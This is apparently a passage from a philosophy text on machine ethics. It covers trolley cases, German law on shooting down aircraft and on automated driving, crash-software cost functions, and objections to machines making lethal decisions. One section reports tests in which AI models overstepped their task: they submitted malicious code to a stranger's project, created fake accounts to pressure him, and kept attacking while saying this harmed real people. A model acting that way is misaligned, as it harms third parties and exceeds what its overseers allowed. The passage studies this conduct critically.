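So far the rescuer has only had to choose whom to help. The trolley cases, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson developed, add the possibility of doing harm. In the switch case, a bystander can divert the trolley from five people onto a side track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. In both cases, acting kills one person and saves five, so a program that minimises deaths treats them the same. Most people think it is permissible to turn the trolley but wrong to push the man.

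Foot relied on the distinction between killing and letting die. She thought the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them, so a doctor may let one patient die in order to give five others the drug, but may not kill one patient to give five others his organs. This distinction cannot separate the trolley cases, since the bystander kills somebody in both.

Another distinction is between harming someone as a means and harming someone as a side effect. Turning the trolley would save the five even if the side track were empty, whereas pushing the man off the footbridge would save them only because his body would stop the trolley. This distinction also has counterexamples. Foot imagined a hospital that could save five patients by making a gas whose fumes would kill another patient, who could not be moved. His death would be a side effect, yet making the gas seems wrong. In Thomson's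 loop case, the side track curves back towards the five, so diverting the trolley saves them only because it hits the one. Many people still think the bystander may divert it. Thomson later decided, in *Turning the Trolley* (2008), that a bystander may not turn the trolley even in the ordinary switch case.

Singer argued in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) that the aversion to pushing the man is an evolved response to close-up violence and gives no reason to treat the cases differently. That may explain why pushing feels worse than pulling a lever. It is less convincing for the organ case, because most people object even if the surgeon works by remote control.

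A self-driving car is more like the driver in Foot's original example than like Thomson's bystander. The driver of a runaway tram will kill five people by staying on course or one by steering away, and Foot thought the driver should steer towards the one. Since he kills somebody either way, the duty not to kill gives him no reason to stay on course. Cars will also rarely need to use anyone's body as a means of saving others. The two distinctions therefore matter less for crash software than the popularity of trolley cases suggests. They matter more for medicine, where some people see taking a ventilator from a patient as killing and others see it as ceasing to help.

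### The German judgment on hijacked aircraft

In Germany the objection to adding up lives has legal force. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, and after an armed man circled Frankfurt's banking district in a small plane in 2003, parliament passed an Aviation Security Act. It let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if hijackers meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop them. Six people complained that the state could now deliberately kill the victims of a crime. The Federal Constitutional Court declared the provision void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*.

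The court held that the state would be treating the passengers and crew as mere objects, "killed as a means to save others". It called the idea that people who board a plane consent to the air force shooting it down "an entirely preposterous fiction". The argument that the passengers would die anyway failed because the constitution protects each life equally, however little of it remains. The court accepted that the state has a duty to protect people on the ground, but held that it may use only constitutional means to do so. It also doubted that a minister would have reliable information to act on. Pilots and cabin crew had told it that people on the ground could hardly know what was happening on board, where the situation might change within seconds.

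The court held that shooting down a plane carrying only attackers would not violate their dignity, because they are responsible for the danger and can end it by turning away. It still struck down the whole provision, because the federal government had no power to use military weapons in such an emergency. It did not decide how criminal law should treat a minister who gave the order regardless.

The court uses "means" more broadly than the philosophers do. Shooting down the plane would protect the people below just as well if no passengers were on board, so the passengers' deaths would be a side effect, as in the switch case. The judgment therefore rules out more than the footbridge intuition would. Obeying it also does more harm. Suppose a plane carrying 100 passengers is flying towards a stadium, where it will kill 5,000 people. If that forecast is certain, obeying the rule lets the 5,000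 die and gives the passengers a few more minutes. The court's doubts about the evidence make its conclusion easier to accept, but it did not base that conclusion on them alone.

### German rules for cars

In 2017 the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, appointed by the transport minister and chaired by a former judge of the Constitutional Court, published twenty rules. When an accident is unavoidable, software must put human life before animals and property, and must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. The rules forbid offsetting victims against one another, but also state that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". People who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who do not.

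The ban on offsetting and the permission to reduce numbers seem to conflict. The Commission explains that programmers work before anyone knows who the victims will be. A program that minimises casualties could be compatible with human dignity if it reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure", because it was then in the interest even of those it later harms. The Commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. It still refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and it could not agree on cases where several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many to save.

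The Commission also thought that programmers could not copy what courts do. A driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court that looks back at the circumstances may find him not culpable. Programmers have to decide in advance, with no specific circumstances to excuse them.

Parliament put part of this into law in 2021. The current road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, as amended in May 2026, requires an autonomous car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm and to give human life the highest priority. If a danger to human lives is unavoidable, the system may not weight them by personal characteristics. The act does not mention the number of people at risk, so it neither repeats the Commission's ban on offsetting nor requires the car to save as many people as it can. In its notes on the bill, the government explained that a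 general rule was more suitable because a list of particular dilemmas would always have gaps. Any program must still respect the constitution, so a manufacturer cannot assume that a program is lawful just because the act does not forbid it.

The European Union adopted the same ban on weighting by personal characteristics in its 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Under those rules, a car also may not rank people outside it below people inside, which rules out the self-protective cars that worried Singer and Tse. Designers must also take the vulnerability of road users into account. A car can therefore give a cyclist more room because she is less protected than someone in a car, though it may be hard to say whether a frail pedestrian's age is a vulnerability or a personal characteristic.

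These rules have governed few vehicles so far. Driverless cars may operate in Germany only in areas that the authorities have approved. Manufacturers have not yet introduced them in significant numbers, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages).

### Would everyone accept the rule in advance?

The Commission's argument from prior risk is attractive because it does not seem to add up lives. Suppose a car's brakes fail and it must hit either one pedestrian or a group of five, and each of the six people is equally likely to be in any of the six places. If the car always hits the one, each person has a 1 in 6 chance of dying. A coin toss would make it 1 in 2, and always hitting the group would make it 5 in 6. Each person, thinking only of their own survival, would choose always hitting the one.

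The argument gets harder when people start from different positions. In a country where 900,000 people travel by car and 100,000 by bicycle, software that minimises deaths will tend to direct danger towards cyclists, because they usually ride alone and cars often carry several people.

| What the software does | Yearly deaths per 100,000 car users | Yearly deaths per 100,000 cyclists | Total deaths |
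|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes but never swerves | 5 | 10 | 45 + 10 = 55 |
| Minimises total deaths | 2 | 14 | 18 + 14 = 32 |
| Minimises total deaths without raising anyone's risk | 3 | 9 | 27 + 9 = 36 |

The second rule saves the most lives, but cyclists are worse off under it than under the first, so it is not in everyone's interest. The third rule benefits everybody, but four more people die under it than under the second. On a strict reading, even the third rule would fail the Commission's condition, because it does not reduce everyone's risk "in equal measure", and hardly any safety measure would.

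A defender of the second rule can ask the cyclist to imagine that she does not know how she travels. Her risk would then be 32 in a million, the lowest of the three. But she does know, and asking her to ignore it revives the disputes about the veil of ignorance. Rawls thought people behind the veil would choose principles of justice that protected whoever ended up worst off, rather than simply maximise the average.

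The answer also depends on the starting point. If human drivers currently kill 20 in every 100,000 cyclists, the second rule makes even cyclists safer than they are today. A manufacturer could truthfully say that every road user gains. A cyclist could reply that the third rule would lower her risk from 14 to 9 while raising each car user's only from 2 to 3. If one compares complaints person by person, as Scanlon does, hers is stronger. The argument from prior risk therefore works when a rule makes everyone safer than any available alternative would, but it needs a further principle for choosing between rules when different groups do best under different ones.

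It may also justify too much. In *The Survival Lottery* (1975), Harris imagined a computer that picks a healthy person at random whenever two patients are dying for lack of organs. Doctors kill that person and use the organs to save the two patients. The scheme lowers everyone's chance of an early death, so everyone has a reason to accept it in advance. Anyone who thinks it is wrong needs a separate ban on killing people as a means, and the trolley cases show how difficult that ban is to define.

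The hijacked plane raises a similar problem. Parliament passed the Aviation Security Act before anyone knew who would be on board, and almost anyone might be a passenger one day and work in a tower block the next. If lower prior risk can justify crash software, it could arguably justify the shoot-down law too. The Commission replies that the victims are still unknown when programmers write the code. But they were also unknown when parliament wrote the law, and by the time the code runs, the car's sensors have detected a particular cyclist. A better answer is that crash software mostly makes small changes to people's chances of injury, whereas the shoot-down order means almost certain death for everyone on the plane. This difference supports software that distributes small risks, but not software that sends a car straight at one person to spare five.

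### Writing the limits into software

Driving software typically compares many possible paths, or trajectories. Designers can program it to discard some before ranking the rest, much as Arkin's ethical governor blocks forbidden attacks. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp described a planner of this kind in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023) and tested it in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. It combines five principles: minimising overall risk, giving priority to the worst-off, treating people equally, taking account of responsibility, and respecting a maximum acceptable risk. In another paper, Geisslinger and other colleagues developed maximum acceptable risk as a standalone criterion for decisions.

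For each person *i*, the planner estimates a risk R_i, the probability of a collision multiplied by the severity of the harm. A simplified cost function in the same spirit, with only two of the principles, is

J = Σ R_i + w · max R_i

The first term is the total risk. The second is the risk to whoever is most exposed, and the weight *w* determines how much that risk counts. The car takes the path with the lowest J.

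Suppose a car has two options. Manoeuvre X exposes one cyclist to a 4 percent risk of death and puts nobody else at risk. Manoeuvre Y spares the cyclist but exposes five other people to a 1 percent risk of death each.

| Measure | Manoeuvre X | Manoeuvre Y | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 0.04 | 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 | X |
| Highest individual risk | 4% | 1% | Y |
| J, if w = 0.3 | 0.04 + 0.012 = 0.052 | 0.05 + 0.003 = 0.053 | X |
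| J, if w = 0.4 | 0.04 + 0.016 = 0.056 | 0.05 + 0.004 = 0.054 | Y |

Software that minimises the total chooses X, and software that minimises the worst individual risk chooses Y. If the formula includes both terms, the choice changes when *w* passes one third, so a small change in *w* can move the danger from the cyclist to the five. Under a fixed limit of 3 percent on any person's risk, the software would reject X whatever the totals are. The German ban on using personal characteristics does not decide between X and Y, because neither calculation uses them.

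Each simple rule gives bad results in extreme cases. If Y endangered 1,000 people instead of five, ten of them would probably die, but a car that minimized only the worst individual risk would still choose Y to spare the cyclist a 4 percent risk. A car that minimized only total expected deaths would kill one person for certain rather than expose 101 people to a 1 percent risk each. A mixed formula with a suitable weight avoids both results, but somebody has to choose the weight, and Rawls's objection does not specify what it should be.

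Both measures also leave out how the risks are connected. If the five people in Y are in different places and their risks are independent, there is a 4.9 percent chance that at least one dies. If they share a minibus and will either all die or all survive, there is a 1 percent chance that all five die. The expected total and the highest individual risk are the same in both cases.

The formula also does not record whether the cyclist was already in danger before the car swerved, or whether hitting her would be the means of slowing the car. Designers could add a filter that discards any path towards a person who was previously safe. That would come close to the Commission's rule against sacrificing people who are not involved, but the software would need a definition of involvement. A pedestrian on the pavement is an easy case. A cyclist waiting at a red light is taking part in traffic but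 has done nothing to create the danger, so the rule could plausibly cover her or leave her out.

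## The objection that only a moral agent may decide to harm someone

Suppose programmers settle who counts as involved, fix the weight *w*, and build a car that always does what a conscientious driver would do. Some philosophers would still object to letting it choose whom to endanger. They argue that the car is not a moral agent because it cannot recognise moral reasons and act on them, so it cannot have duties or deserve blame. In their view, a decision can wrong the person it harms because no moral agent made it, even if a good person would have decided the same way.

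### Harm that breaches no duty

The philosopher Linda Eggert develops this objection in *Autonomised Harming* (2023). The title refers to delegated decisions about whether and whom to harm. She limits her argument to narrow AI, systems built for one kind of task, such as driving or identifying targets.

Eggert starts from a puzzle about rights. On the standard view, a pedestrian's right not to be harmed corresponds to other people's duty not to harm her, and violating the right requires breaching the duty. Only an agent with certain powers of understanding and control can have duties. A self-driving car lacks those powers but acts with considerable independence, a combination Eggert calls "agency without duties". If the car kills the pedestrian even though its designers tested it properly and its owner maintained it, no person has breached a duty and the car had none to breach, so it seems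 that nobody violated her rights.

Often a human will be at fault, which would explain the wrong. Eggert is interested in harms that nobody can trace to a human failing, which also raise the worry about responsibility gaps. She considers three ways of dealing with these harms.

Eggert finds it inadequate to call the pedestrian's death bad luck, like a lightning strike or a shark attack. Unless the pedestrian had made herself liable to harm, as an unjust attacker does, she had a right not to be harmed, and harming her should have serious moral consequences, such as a claim to compensation. Her death seems unlike both a killing by a reckless driver and an accident with a trolley that the wind set rolling.

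This reply is weaker than it looks, because Eggert accepts elsewhere that people can owe compensation without being morally responsible, for instance because they benefited. A society could treat the death as bad luck and still pay the family. It could not truthfully tell them that somebody had wronged her, but a defender of the bad-luck view would say that nobody had.

Another response draws on Judith Jarvis Thomson, who argued in *The Realm of Rights* (1990) that something can violate a person's rights without being a moral agent. The car could then have violated the pedestrian's rights, which would support her family's claim. But a falling boulder or a charging tiger could then violate rights too, and Jeff McMahan objected that neither can, because neither is subject to moral constraints. Eggert thinks that applying Thomson's view only to machines would probably require a new category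 of agent that can breach duties but cannot meaningfully fulfil them. She suspects that this would be hard to reconcile with the idea that only responsible agents are subject to moral constraints.

The last response is to build machines that behave as though they had duties. Eggert calls this the "moral room", after Mahi Hardalupas's adaptation of a thought experiment by John Searle. Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Hardalupas's rulebook gives answers to moral problems instead. A weapon built this way might never attack a civilian, but Eggert replies that fulfilling a duty means deliberately doing what morality requires, knowing that one could do otherwise.

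### Moral receptiveness

The moral room lacks what Eggert calls moral receptiveness. This includes perceiving the moral features of a situation as moral, reasoning about them even when the situation is new, and caring about getting the answer right. A driver who must hit one of two people sees that both have a claim on her, thinks about which claim is stronger, and is horrified at having to choose. Eggert counts the horror as part of responsible agency and writes that "some things should be difficult."

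She concludes that people owe it to one another to entrust moral judgements only to agents who can want to do the right thing. She says this is why nobody would appoint psychopaths as criminal judges and why parents must raise their children to be capable of compassion. Some humans also lack moral receptiveness, but she takes this to mean only that fewer humans are fit to make such decisions. She treats the duty as a reason against delegation that other reasons may outweigh. The duty probably matters most where a decision involves judging what is just or sacrificing innocent people, and it does not matter for sorting recycling.

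The comparison with judges can mislead, because people would expect a psychopath to pass worse sentences. To isolate Eggert's point, we can imagine a psychopath whose sentences consistently match those of the country's best judge. Many people would still want him removed as a judge. But anyone who realizes they objected only to the bad sentences they expected will find little in Eggert's argument to make them object to an equally accurate machine.

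### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser had already raised a similar objection to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They wanted an objection that no improvement in the technology could remove. Their opening argument, as Danaher (2015) sets it out in *Should we stop killer robots*, is that a machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can reduce it to a complete list of principles, which they cannot do. In support, Purves and his co-authors cite the philosopher John McDowell, who wrote in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, cases will arise in which applying it mechanically seems wrong.

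Danaher doubts both premises, and later developments support his doubts about the first. He pointed out that a machine might learn from many examples without anyone writing the principles down, which is roughly how today's language models acquired whatever grasp of morality they have. He also asks whether moral judgement matters enough to justify more mistakes. In his example, a soldier with sound judgement is slow and picks the wrong target 20 percent of the time, while a weapon with no moral judgement does so 5 percent of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, the soldier would hit 200 wrong targets and the weapon 50. Anyone who prefers the soldier has to explain why his capacity for judgement justifies hitting 150 more wrong targets.

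Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that just war theory, which concerns when and how people may fight, requires soldiers to act for the right reasons as well as hit the right targets. A soldier might enlist because he hates the enemy's ethnic group, yet kill only people whom the laws of war allow him to kill. Most people would be uneasy about sending him, even if a better-motivated soldier would have killed the same people. Acting for a reason probably requires beliefs and desires, or something like them. They think a machine has neither and so cannot act for the right reasons, though they accept that a large enough improvement in results could outweigh this.

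The racist soldier is a poor comparison because he has a bad reason, while the weapon has none. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that the objection "cuts both ways". If most soldiers kill from evil motives, a concern about motives would favour replacing them with machines. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, goes further, arguing that, as far as reasons for acting are concerned, weapons that cannot act for the wrong reasons are worse than ideal troops but preferable to ordinary troops, who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right reasons.

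Young's conclusion depends on how much bad motives matter. Suppose ordinary troops kill 100 enemy soldiers, 80 of them for the right reasons and 20 out of hatred, while a weapon would kill the same 100 for no reason. If good reasons count in favour of the troops and bad ones against them, the troops do better than the weapon unless a killing from hatred counts at least four times as much as one for the right reasons. Young could give hatred that much weight, or hold that nobody may send troops who are likely to kill from hatred, but would need a separate argument for either position.

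Nobody knows the real proportions. In the US Army survey from Iraq that Arkin relies on, soldiers admitted abuses, and *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* points out that many soldiers also reported not knowing what counts as a war crime. The survey is better evidence about soldiers' conduct and training than about why those who obeyed the rules fired.

Purves and his co-authors hoped that their objection would not apply to driverless cars, but conceded that it might have to. A car that chooses between two pedestrians also does not act for reasons. At most, they can say that cars rarely make such choices, while weapons make them routinely.

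### Respect and dignity

Other critics focus on the person who is killed. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called on states in 2013 to suspend work on weapons that kill without human control. He argued that such a weapon reduces its target to data and leaves the target no one to appeal to for mercy. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2012 that a killing is arbitrary unless a human has considered the value of that particular life and decided to take it. He concluded that states may not delegate the decision to a machine, however accurate.

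In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow begins with Thomas Nagel's view that even in war, anyone who intentionally does something to another person must treat that person as a subject. A soldier who checks whether someone is a combatant acknowledges that he might have a right not to be attacked, and so acknowledges his humanity. On Sparrow's account, when a weapon selects the target, nobody seems to be in that relationship with the person targeted.

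Sparrow then raises the main difficulty himself. An officer who launches a cruise missile at a set of coordinates rarely knows whom it will kill, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. If respect is possible in those cases, it is presumably also possible for an officer who uses an autonomous weapon as her tool. Jenkins and Purves, in a reply also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), argue that the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is an illusion. One could also condemn missiles and mines, which Sparrow notes do make people uneasy, but the objection would then be to anonymous killing in general.

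So Sparrow relies on convention instead. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime because it expresses contempt, even though the dead man doesn't suffer, and convention partly determines which acts express contempt. Most people already think that sending a robot to kill someone shows deep disrespect for human life. Sparrow thinks this is enough to justify a treaty banning autonomous weapons as evil in themselves, though he admits that relying on convention makes the case weaker than critics of the weapons might like. The case also depends on opinion, which may change as people get used to the weapons. Skerker and colleagues add that the other methods usually considered evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, cause gratuitous suffering, whereas autonomous weapons need not.

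Skerker and colleagues propose a different basis for the same intuition. Soldiers on both sides, they suggest, give up their right not to be attacked, but only to opponents who can reason about whether to kill and who understand the value of a life. A machine cannot understand that value because it has no projects of its own and no sense that it will die, so a soldier cannot pass his permission to kill on to it. This might explain why a missile is different, since the officer who aims it is using her own permission. But the argument relies on the disputed doctrine that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill, and Skerker and colleagues do not expect to persuade those who reject it. The argument also does not apply to patients or pedestrians, who have not given up any such right.

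Any view that treats the lack of a human decision as a wrong has awkward implications for landmines. An ordinary mine kills soldiers and children alike. If engineers gave it sensors that let it spare children, the improved mine would choose its victims without being able to act for the right reasons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser concede that this is an objection to the improved mine but not to the ordinary one. They add that the ability to spare civilians is a moral improvement to weigh against the objection. This is sensible, but the objection might then never change a decision when the machine is clearly better at sparing people.

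The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubts that autonomous weapons pose a special threat to dignity. In a 2016 essay he argued that whether an aircraft has a pilot makes no difference to the dignity of the people it bombs. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, took a more moderate view in 2019. She concluded that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity in several senses of the word, but that other weapons and technologies do so too. She advised opponents to combine the dignity argument with others, such as whether the weapons can obey the laws of war and whether they make war more likely. The German judgment on hijacked aircraft also supports Birnbacher's doubt. The court found that shooting down the aircraft would treat the passengers as objects even though a minister would have given the order, so a human decision does not guarantee respect.

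A person in danger may also care far more about surviving than about what is going on in the attacker's mind. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* replies to a version of this point from the military analyst Paul Scharre. It accepts that death by robot need not be a worse death, but says the wrong lies in failing to give people what moral agents owe one another. But people can give up much of what others owe them. If an attack near a village would kill 4 percent of the villagers if soldiers carried it out but 1 percent if machines did, most villagers would surely choose the machines.

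Sparrow discusses the claim that people in the tribal areas of Pakistan preferred drone strikes to the more destructive operations of the Pakistani army. He calls such consent coerced, because the civilians bear no responsibility for the conflict and can choose only between dangers. He is right that their preference does not justify the attack, but if the attack will happen anyway, their preference is good evidence about which method treats them better. This reply works less well for the soldiers the weapon is meant to kill, since a more accurate weapon makes their deaths more likely.

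### Do the designers decide?

The most direct answer to the whole objection is that moral agents still make the decision, only earlier. Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, separates original decisions, which set the rules, from derivative decisions, which apply them. For example, a nurse in an emergency department follows the hospital's guidelines and puts a young woman with chest pain low in the queue, because women of her age rarely have heart problems. She has a heart attack while she waits. If the guidelines were flawed, the people who wrote them are responsible, since the nurse did his job correctly. Alrawashdeh would let computers make derivative decisions of this kind, as long as a person accepts responsibility for them.

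This largely answers the objection as it applies to the Pittsburgh point table. The people who wrote the table could recognise moral reasons, and they argued about how much an expected death within the year should count. A computer that adds up the points decides no more than a nurse who adds them up. The case of a learned predictor is less clear, because its developers chose what to predict but not the patterns it uses. When a hospital asks a general-purpose model which of two patients should have the ventilator, and gives it no rule, the hospital has decided only to ask, and no person has decided how to choose between the patients. Sparrow notices the same tension in the case for autonomous weapons. The more their advocates praise a machine's ability to make complex decisions alone, the harder it is to believe that it merely carries out an officer's intentions.

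Even when a machine follows fixed rules, its designer's decision may differ morally from the one a person at the scene would face. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, argue that it is sometimes permissible to program a machine to do what would be wrong for a person. One of their reasons is that people can know in advance how the machine will behave, which can change what they do. For example, it would be wrong for a soldier to retaliate when retaliation can no longer save anyone, but an enemy who knows that a machine will certainly retaliate may never attack. Their other reason is that programmers do not know who will gain or lose. The German Ethics Commission also relied on this reason when it defended software that reduces casualties.

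Eggert worries about a related possibility, that pushing the man off the footbridge may be wrong partly because of what it shows about the person who pushes him. If so, a robot that pushed him would not share that fault, and people could make a forbidden act permissible just by handing it to a machine. She suggests avoiding this by basing the machine's rules on the rights of possible victims, with a rule such as "never kill civilians". A rule of that kind would protect the man whether a person or a machine was going to push him.

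She also points out that standards for machines may need to be stricter than those for people. Fear and confusion can partly excuse a soldier who kills an innocent person, but these excuses don't apply to machines. A driver may put her own life ahead of a stranger's, but a state that regulates every car must value all its citizens' lives equally. If so, copying a good human driver may be the wrong goal for the software.

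Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend autonomous weapons without appealing to overall outcomes. They argue that the crucial question is whether the weapons redistribute the risks of war fairly, and that some could. Their argument requires the people who design and deploy the weapon to justify themselves, so the machine's lack of moral agency matters little.

### Machines that can discuss moral reasons

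Eggert wrote about narrow systems, and a car's braking software has no moral thoughts. The general-purpose models of 2026 can explain why the footbridge case differs from the switch case, and they can explain similar differences between cases nobody has published. This is some evidence against her claim that machines cannot reason about unfamiliar moral problems, though not directly against her claim that they do not care about the answers.

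Studies of the models' moral reasoning have had mixed results. Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025) that Americans rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than advice from the *New York Times* ethics columnist. Those ratings measure how good the advice seemed. In the same year, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found that language models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, and that most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a dilemma could reverse their advice. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies.

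A more recent investigation compared models' statements with their actions. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press him to accept it.

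Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run in simulation. They stopped it just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its own work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation. With about four of these added, the model answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. Yet even with all 16, it went on attacking in every run they observed. Six of the seven models they tested this way often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that an attack would harm real people.

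Between 11 and 57 percent of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained some explicit reasoning about harm. But Mythos 5 often reached the convenient conclusion that the maintainer was not real. It inferred, for example, that he was an AI because his project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers keep such files too.

The gap between judgement and conduct shows that a model's answers to moral questions are poor evidence of how it will act in the middle of a task. A hospital or an army that approved a system because it discussed dilemmas well would be testing the wrong thing. The experiment does not show that the models fail to understand moral reasons. People also do what they know to be wrong, and others blame them for it rather than conclude that they are not moral agents. The experiment also does not show how a model would behave in triage,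 since Järviniemi and colleagues studied only simulated cybersecurity tasks, which some of the models suspected were simulated.

Eggert requires a decision-maker to care. Evidence that a real person would suffer did not reduce Mythos 5's attacks, but the attacks fell to 3 runs in 25 when the researchers added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack. That looks more like partial obedience than concern for the victim, although a single series of experiments is not enough to establish why a model acts as it does.

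Philosophers disagree about whether any machine could be a moral agent. Alrawashdeh thinks a computer that listed every moral fact would still know them only superficially unless it was conscious and could feel pain. Gudmunsen's *Artificial Moral Agency* argues that moral agency does not require consciousness, so artificial moral agents are possible. *AI and the future of IR* takes a middle position, that machines currently lack the "reflexive autonomy" moral agency needs. Better behaviour will never answer the objection if Alrawashdeh is right, but it might if Gudmunsen is, provided researchers can tell a machine that responds to moral reasons from one that has learned to pass their tests.

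Claude Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, did not attack in any of the replays. Its reasoning also showed more awareness that someone might be testing it, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether it had become more considerate of strangers or better at recognising a test.

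## Religious objections and permissions

Pope Leo XIV objects to killing by machines, however well the machines perform. His first encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), was published in May 2026. It deals mainly with AI and rules out letting a machine make a lethal decision. Recent papal texts on the subject mostly concern who may decide. Judaism and Islam have no equivalent of the pope, and their scholars often reason from old cases about besieged travellers, arrows and sinking ships, which mostly concern who may be sacrificed for whom.

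### Leo's argument about calculation

The central passage is paragraph 198, which the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) discusses in *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026). Leo writes that moral judgement "cannot be reduced to calculation", because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person. He concludes that nobody may entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems.

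He needs two more premises to reach that conclusion. One is that machines lack conscience and responsibility and cannot recognise anyone as a person. Two Vatican departments had already defended this premise in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI that Pope Francis approved. They hold that only human beings are moral agents, because only humans freely make decisions and accept the consequences.

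The other premise is that every lethal decision needs a fresh moral judgement. This is easier to doubt because, as Alrawashdeh argues, people may already have made the judgement when they wrote the rules. Leo could answer that nobody can recognise someone as a person before knowing who they are. That answer would also count against the cruise missile in Sparrow's example, but Leo might accept this, since he next writes that any technology that allows attacks "without seeing the face of human beings" makes conflict morally easier to start.

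Pope Francis distinguished choosing from deciding in his address to the G7 leaders, published in the Vatican's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024). He said that a machine makes a technical choice among options using fixed criteria or statistics, while a person can also decide, which takes practical wisdom. His example was software that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend, to help a judge who is considering home confinement. The software sorts the prisoner into categories, but he thought a machine could not take into account that people develop and can surprise everyone. He also said that an ethical decision considers values and duties as well as outcomes.

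The example is weaker than the distinction. A judge cannot foresee a surprise either, and a good statistical model at least estimates how often prisoners of a certain kind act contrary to the forecast. But a judge can give someone a chance that the odds do not support, and answer for that decision afterwards.

In paragraph 200, Leo sets three requirements for the use of force: a clear chain of responsibility that ends with a person, human control of lethal force, and an international framework to restrain the arms race and protect civilians. According to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026), both popes also argued that handing lethal decisions to algorithms shields politicians and commanders from the moral weight of what they do. A utilitarian could accept that argument, if it is true, without accepting any claims about conscience.

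### Does the rule reach hospitals?

Leo's phrase "or otherwise irreversible" fits the passage better if it applies only to force in war, though the words could also cover a program that gives the last ventilator to one patient while another dies. The passage is about war, the USCCB presents the phrase as a limit on force, and the ban in paragraph 200 mentions only lethal force. In that setting, an irreversible decision could be one to destroy a dam.

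*Antiqua et Nova* states that treatment decisions must stay with human beings and "should never be delegated to AI". It also rejects using AI to choose patients "based predominantly on economic measures or metrics of efficiency". This rules out a program that simply buys the most quality-adjusted life years for the money, but the word "predominantly" leaves room to consider costs. As Catholic Outlook's *Magnifica Humanitas* explains, the note carries less weight than the encyclical because it came from Vatican departments, whereas an encyclical has the full authority of papal social teaching.

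Catholic bodies accept some calculation in triage. In March 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, which advises the pope on medical ethics, wrote that doctors short of equipment could consider each patient's prognosis and expected benefit. It added that age must not be the only, automatic criterion, and that all lives have equal value. A doctor could use a survival score without violating this advice.

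The Vatican's ban does not apply to the Pittsburgh point table, which is a sheet of paper and not AI. Yet the Vatican note calls for medical staff to use "all their skill and intelligence" in ethical choices about their patients, and a physician who must follow the table's total has little more opportunity to do so than a program has.

The ban on delegating treatment is also hard to apply literally. An implanted defibrillator detects a deadly heart rhythm and shocks the heart within seconds, without human approval. A Catholic could say that the cardiologist decided when she set the device's thresholds, and that the device only makes what Francis called a technical choice. That answer is reasonable, but the makers of a braking system could also give it, as could a hospital whose doctors had approved every rule in its triage software.

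### Double effect

Catholic moralists judge many harmful acts by the doctrine of double effect, which they trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. It permits an act with a foreseen bad effect on four conditions:

1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The agent intends only the good effect.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

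Suppose an officer bombs a weapons factory and foresees that two people in a nearby house will die. She does not want their deaths, and the bombing would work equally well if the house were empty. She must still judge whether destroying the factory is worth two lives, which requires considering numbers. Software could help by estimating how many people are at home. The doctrine therefore allows calculation, but only after the first three conditions have ruled some acts out.

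Suppose the officer launches an autonomous weapon that searches a district and picks its own targets. Only the officer has intentions, but she may not know which house the weapon will endanger, so it is unclear what she has weighed against what. She could meet the fourth condition with a forecast for the whole district. Leo would still forbid the attack, because a machine would make the lethal decision. His rule therefore restricts who may decide, in addition to the older restrictions on what anyone may do.

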